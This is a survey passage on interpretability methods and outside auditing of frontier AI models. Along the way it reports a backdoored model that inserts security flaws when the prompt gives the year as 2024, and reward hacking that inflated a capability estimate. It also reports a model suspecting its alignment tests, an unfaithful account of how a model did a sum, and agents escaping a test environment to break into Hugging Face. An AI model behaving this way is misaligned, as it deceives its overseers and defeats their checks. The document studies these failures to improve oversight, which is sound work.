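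A model can have more features than it has numbers to store them in. Researchers call this superposition, and in many of their methods they assume that models do it. Suppose a model has only two numbers and uses (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (−1, −1) for computer code. If only one of these is present, anyone who knows the scheme can tell which. But if all three occur together, they add up to (0, 0), which looks the same as none of them, so the scheme works only if few features are active at once.

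Researchers who already know which concept they want to find can train a probe for it, like the one that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. As with that probe, success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. For a photograph that a model has labelled "bird", the simplest map shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the bird score. If *S* is the score and *x* the list of pixel values, the map is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*. Other methods modify the gradient to make the map clearer. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works back through the network.

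People expect any sensible explanation to highlight the bird, so a map that does can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output end. A fully randomised network can't recognise anything, so its map should look very different from the trained network's.

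The plain gradient map and the map from a method called GradCAM both changed. Guided Backpropagation and a related method produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. With some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible even though the map's underlying values had changed a great deal. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so features of the image remain visible in the map.

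Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the answers, and some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Several maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that these results depend on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. Guided Backpropagation can therefore be useful on some tasks, but anyone relying on a map should repeat the randomisation test on their own model and data.

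Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image the model relied on. If the map highlights a bird's beak, the model may have used the beak's shape, its colour or the angle of the head.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to split a model's activations into features without anyone naming the features in advance. It rebuilds each list of activations *x* by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary:

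*x̂* = Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, which the autoencoder learns, and *z*ⱼ is how strongly that direction is active. Most of the *z*ⱼ should be zero. In its standard form, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features or using them strongly. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. If one more feature, active at strength 1, would reduce the error by 2, training favours using it when λ is 1 but not when λ is 3. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features.

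Researchers then collect the passages of text that activate each feature most and write a label describing what they have in common. A dictionary can have 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a language model usually writes the labels. Another check, the automatic interpretability score, measures how well a model can use a label to pick out the text that activates the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested attribution maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models.

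A network with random weights can't write a sentence, but it still responds consistently to the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature in it. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

The features did differ in a way the score didn't measure. Those in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The result shows that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model learned, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

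Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making parts of the autoencoder itself random. They froze either the directions or the patterns of activity at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained everything else as usual.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
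|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a little too harsh. The version with limited movement did especially well, but its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

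In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones, which contribute little to the average error. This is a concern for anyone using autoencoders to look for a hidden objective, which might affect the activations only rarely.

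Barez and colleagues add that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A feature can also fail to activate where expected. For example, one that seems to detect words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders, though imperfect, helped with a practical task, detecting users' harmful requests to a chat model. The test included new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

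An ordinary probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

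The autoencoders did reveal that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, so a detector could have learned to look for brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot this kind of flaw about as well. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

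The researcher Sam Marks objected in an online discussion that the DeepMind results don't test whether autoencoders break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not make a better detector than a probe trained for the job. He is right that these are separate questions, and the results are good evidence against using autoencoders to detect harmful requests but weaker evidence about whether their features are real. A DeepMind researcher replied that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

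### Changing a component and watching the output

Neither a map nor a list of features shows that a particular part of the model caused an answer. To test that, researchers change the part and see what happens. In a common method called activation patching, they:

1. run the model on an input and record a measure of its output, such as the probability of the right answer;
2. run it again, but replace the activations of one component with those from a different input;
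3. let the rest of the calculation proceed normally, and compare the outputs.

The difference is the component's effect on that input. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when researchers replace everything else.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have memorised the connection between the two cities, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used an internal representation of the state to reach its answer, though the researchers also found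 signs of a memorised shortcut.

They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features put the sum at about 92. Another gave its last digit as 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these point to 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when a user asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was unfaithful, although the answer was right and the method would have worked.

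The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text without explicit sums. In one academic reference, the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started in 1960. The correct year is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

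Interventions can also support claims about planning. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet, its features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. Changing these features at the line break changed the rhyme, but changing them at later words had no effect. A reader couldn't tell from the finished poem whether the model had planned the rhyme or found it at the last moment.

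These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems. To trace the features, they replaced part of the model with a simplified version that has 30 million features and doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The interventions on the original model are therefore better evidence than the diagrams.

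### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation of a network's workings can pass the same intervention test. For example, a network could compute the rule "A or B, but not both" in different ways. It could compute "A or B" and then rule out the case where both are true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. Both methods give the same output for every input, so nobody can tell which one the network uses by looking only at its behaviour.

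Inspecting a model's internal workings may not yield a single explanation of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on simple logical tasks, using networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits (sets of connected components) could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests for the same network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of one network.

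Researchers who find one explanation that fits a large model usually can't rule out others, because nobody can list all the possible explanations. Redundancy makes this harder. If two components can each do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

There is also more than one published explanation of how language models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that these models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a method similar to turning a clock hand. Different models may add differently, or the two explanations may describe similar calculations in different terms.

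An explanation of a model's answer can be useful even if other explanations also fit. For example, someone who wants to change the last digit of a sum needs to know only which features to change. But showing that one explanation fits is not enough to support a claim that it is *the* reason for the answer.

Researchers are trying to make the explanations less ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that retrains a language model together with its autoencoder so that the feature directions overlap less, which makes the features easier to recover reliably. Because retraining changes the model, the method can't explain a model that a company already sells.

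### The blind auditing exercise

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked several teams to investigate it, to test whether auditors could find a problem without being told what it was. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the training data.

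The exercise is good evidence that more access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and doesn't examine the model at all, had been a good alternative in the exercise. He concluded that the task needed interpretability less than he had thought.

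The researchers had also planted the hidden objective themselves. An objective that developed by accident in ordinary training might leave fewer traces in the data, which would make searching the data less useful. Seth and Sankarapu cite a later study in which auditors caught a saboteur model before deployment, but that model was overt, which should make it easier to catch than one that hides its intentions.

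### The argument against relying on behaviour

Seth and Sankarapu's paper, published in May 2026, argues that governments now ask for assurances that behavioural tests can't provide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, isn't developing ways to escape control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
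2. The evidence that developers provide comes mainly from documents and from the model's behaviour in tests.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model that has no such objective.
4. Results that would be the same either way can't show that the objective is absent.
5. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish the two cases, but outside verifiers rarely have the necessary access, and the methods are immature.

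They conclude that laws should limit how much weight behavioural evidence carries, and that outside testers should start collecting some internal evidence too. They accept that behavioural tests are enough for many other claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or stays within set limits on bias.

The first premise is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the original legal text. One of the four, California's SB 53, requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They treat the stronger demand as implicit in the law, but concede that regulators may have deliberately chosen to require a good process instead of proof. They also wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

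An experiment from 2024 supports the third premise. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

A clean result on behavioural tests can still be evidence against a hidden objective. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that her tests would expose it half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5% (0.05/0.95). If the tests would never expose it, the chance stays at 10%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a capable model that is trying to hide something, so nobody can say how much a clean result should lower the estimate.

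### Whether interpretability could fill the gap

Simple probes have the best results so far. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour in the 2024 experiment was about to appear. Seth and Sankarapu cite another study in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even a detector this good would raise many false alarms if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of those but also flag about 1,000 honest responses, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An investigator could follow up a hundred alarms by hand, but a company with millions of users would need further automatic checks.

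Building a probe also requires examples of what it should detect. Researchers could produce these examples because they knew which behaviour they had planted or what kind of deception they were testing. If a probe finds nothing, the model may still have a different objective, or represent the same one in an unfamiliar way. This is the problem in the third premise again, because a model with an unrecognised objective and a model with none could both pass the probe.

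Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that combines three kinds of internal evidence. To support a claim that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, for example, a developer would supply a probe that recognises such requests, an activation-patching result that identifies the components behind the refusals, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat each analysis on sealed hardware and publish the result even if it failed. The probe would have to rank a relevant case above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time.

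Agreement between the three would be better evidence than any one of them, although a developer could still train its model to pass. The pilot tests whether a known safeguard works in a stated context, so passing it wouldn't rule out an objective that nobody knows about, which is the paper's main concern. Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of the method feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks for the largest models.

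Interpretability can therefore add evidence about specific, known properties, especially if the developer cooperates. It can't yet show that a model has no hidden objectives, and the experiments with artificial features suggest it may miss rare ones.

### What a transparency claim must show

Someone who says "we understand how this model adds" should be able to say how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Barez and colleagues propose measures for this. If *M* is the model's normal performance, *M*₋ its performance with the component disabled, and *M*₊ its performance with everything except the component disabled, then

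necessity = 1 − *M*₋/*M* and sufficiency = *M*₊/*M*

Suppose a model gets 90% of two-digit sums right. With its supposed addition circuit disabled it gets 27%, and with only that circuit working normally it gets 63%. Necessity and sufficiency are then both 70%. This would be typical, since Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The rest may come from backup mechanisms or unusual cases, which could be the ones that matter most for safety.

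The claim also has to specify which inputs it covers. An explanation tested on sums written as "36+59=" may not apply to sums written in words, and a good result on a few chosen examples doesn't show how often the method fails. Barez and colleagues recommend testing reworded inputs and reporting the share of inputs on which the component has a meaningful effect.

Finally, the claim needs a control that could have undermined it. For an attribution map or an autoencoder, this can be the same method applied to a model with random weights. For a circuit, it can be a random set of components of the same size. If disabling such a set reduced the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its necessity would be 10%, and the circuit's 70% would be impressive by comparison. If the random set also scored 70%, the researchers would have learned only that damaging the model makes it less accurate. For a practical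 tool, the control is the best simple alternative, which in DeepMind's test was an ordinary probe.

An explanation that passes these tests may still do little to help the people it is meant for. Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve their predictions, it hasn't made the model more transparent to them.

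## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Outside testers usually have less to gain from a good result than the developer does. They may try methods that the developer didn't think of, and readers can compare their published reports with the developer's own account.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, published a correction of this kind after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell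 to about 6 hours.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, sorts outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from them. They can also test a claim with their own methods, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. Contributing expertise doesn't make a result independent, because a developer that designs a better test with a virologist's help is still evaluating its own model.

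### What outsiders need

Testers distinguish three kinds of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds some intermediate numbers, such as logits, the raw scores used to calculate the probability of each possible next token. White-box access includes the weights and activations. Testers may also need a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They need logs, internal documents and interviews with staff to check claims about the company.

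Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

Outside investigators can face narrow terms. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, which METR published. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Even if they answered all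 seven questions correctly, readers can't know what other questions would have revealed.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, to keep their held-out tests intact. A developer that sees the questions could train on them, even by accident.

Timing also matters. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit if companies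 adopt the proposal, but its point about timing is sound.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

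### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements are largely true |
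| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, internal records, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
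| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools have no hidden flaws |

Suppose a developer reports a good score on a safety test. An AAL-1 auditor can run other tests on the model, but mostly has to rely on the developer's account of which model it is and how the original test was run. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests and checks that the model is the one customers use, which would catch careless work or selective reporting. A developer with a second, secret model could still pass. An AAL-3 auditor tracks how the developer uses its computing power and would probably notice a large training run missing from the records. AAL-4 allows for the possibility that the developer has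 falsified those records.

The right level depends on the claim. AAL-1 may be enough to show that a system has an ability if auditors watch it solve new problems they wrote themselves. Verifying that a company is not developing a more dangerous model requires at least AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They also concede that some other industries wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. Many of the authors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo.

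### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much each resource helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as probes to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also helped, especially with larger probes. These results are unsurprising, because an auditor can measure the gap from the model's outputs alone.

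In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score and the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69.

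The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the models were instructed to deceive and gave wrong answers to questions they otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, probes averaged 0.90 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. They averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

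The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to guessing. Extra training data often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector that works well on one kind of deception will work on a new kind.

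Auditors and developers can use these results to negotiate access. A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could offer more queries for a fairness audit, but more queries would not help detect manipulation if the auditor saw only final predictions.

The experiments are far from an audit of a commercial system, though. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. Some charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact scores.

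In the study, "compute" meant the size of the probe. Its small effect on lie detection is therefore weak evidence about capability tests, where auditors need computing power to run the model itself. In a cybersecurity test by AISI that OpenAI describes, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

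### Turning access into evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report treats assessors' access partly as a security risk. It recommends giving them relevant documents and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but it also raises the question of who decides what is necessary, which matters because assessors can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

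By September 2026, leading companies had promised outsiders much more access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful. Access alone is not evidence, because an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still run a contaminated test or test a different version from the one on sale.

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers much of what evaluators need, beyond access, to produce evidence. OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing and to choose the harness accordingly. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attack they can reasonably expect. Their reports should give the budget and number of tries and explain how they checked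 for faulty tasks, contamination, refusals, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance.

One of its examples shows why those checks belong in the report. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these runs, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested, so the correct answers are less reassuring than they would seem on their own.

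The guidance barely covers whether evaluators are free to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing. The company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

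A developer's right to approve reports can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose half of all assessments find a serious problem, and the developer approves every favourable report but only half of the unfavourable ones. Readers would then see two favourable reports for each unfavourable one. The contract excerpts don't show that OpenAI has done this, and SecureBio was able to publish its unfavourable finding about an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

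### ARC Prize's testing policy

An evaluator can protect its independence by committing to rules before it knows the results. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* sets such rules for the puzzles that GPT-6 Astra nearly solved in one harness.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on tasks that it doesn't publish, and requires every company that runs a model for these tests to agree not to retain the data. AI companies may donate money or computing credits. ARC Prize names all donors and says they get no special access to private tasks and no influence over what it tests. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests, and stay out of decisions about that company. A panel of three academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

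The foundation publishes a result within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. No sponsor can extend the deadline, so a developer can't hide a bad score for a model it sells. However, the deadline doesn't apply to a version that the developer tests but never releases. The policy discourages developers from using the tests to improve their models, but it doesn't commit the foundation to publishing every private attempt.

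ARC Prize admits that its main weakness is that the tasks pass through outside companies' servers, usually the developer's own. Agreements forbid the companies from keeping the tasks, but ARC Prize can't inspect every server to confirm that they comply. It calls the tasks "semi-private" because some could leak despite the agreements. Secure hardware might reduce the need for trust. For now, the foundation also replaces the benchmark about once a year and watches for suspicious differences between scores on public and semi-private tasks.

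When outside researchers submit a system, ARC Prize normally accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. For commercial models, it only monitors the gap.

The policy says that a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign of leaks. This makes sense if models normally do better on the public tasks, because leaks would raise the semi-private score towards the public one. But ARC Prize says the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the semi-private ones, so leaks of the semi-private games should widen the gap. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap can't be used to tell whether tasks have leaked.

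Publishing a policy also lets outsiders check whether the evaluator follows it. ARC Prize says no semi-private test run may cost more than $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra run in its published comparison cost at least $17,000. The foundation may have made an exception or define a run differently, but it explains neither in the policy.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it didn't reveal that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, and Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day. Critics soon learned that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

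Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and to all the solutions except those for a set of 50, which Epoch was still completing. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

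In the companies' defence, a benchmark this hard is expensive to make, and Epoch had approached several potential funders. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

The critics reasonably objected that a developer that promises not to train on the test problems can still tune its model to them, by testing many versions and keeping the changes that raise the score. No other developer had the same chance to do this, and outsiders had no way to check a verbal agreement.

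The 50 withheld solutions were a useful but limited safeguard. OpenAI still had the questions, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. The set was also small. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and about 3 on the other 250. The score on the 250 would have to be roughly 13 points higher than the score on the 50 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

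Readers in December 2024 reasonably assumed that no developer had seen the FrontierMath test, and they would probably have trusted the o3 score less if they had known the terms. None of this shows that the score was false. Epoch now discloses on the benchmark's page that OpenAI supports the project.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about communication with METR. The Associated Press covered the dismissals that month in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks".

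OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

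Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to restrict how staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited, and an employee can break those restrictions while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the rules.

Regardless of who was right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute like this may tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could reduce this risk by stating which staff may share what, through which channels, and who settles disagreements.

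### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Developers usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule important but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

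One remedy is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist auditor would have to take on other work too.

Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave very few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, and recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks. Brundage and colleagues also call for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for new ways to pay auditors without relying on the audited company.

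The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control of their reports. It says developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. The forum also has a standard for independent evaluation, AEF-1.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large loopholes. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator's sister works at the company he is evaluating and offers him a job there at four times his salary. Readers need to know about such incentives to take them into account, though the incentives don't prove that anyone has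 softened a report. ARC Prize's rule on pending employment addresses one of these gaps.

### How long a finding stays valid

An audit describes a system at a particular time, and developers can change the model, its safeguards or its harness within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changes, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor has reviewed it.

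Frequent model releases make the length of an outside audit a practical problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If an auditor had started a three-week assessment on the day the first model launched and taken another month to publish, the newer model would have arrived soon afterward.

A finding that a version of a system can do a task stays true for as long as that version exists. A better harness may later disprove a finding that it can't, and a newly discovered attack can disprove a finding that its safeguards work.

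Brundage and colleagues suggest checking fast-changing things more often. Auditors could review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of deployed systems continuously. There is no agreement yet on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit.

Continuous monitoring also makes it harder to keep a test secret. An auditor who reruns the same private tasks every week will notice large changes sooner, but the tasks could leak each time they run on the developer's servers.

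## Cryptographic and hardware checks

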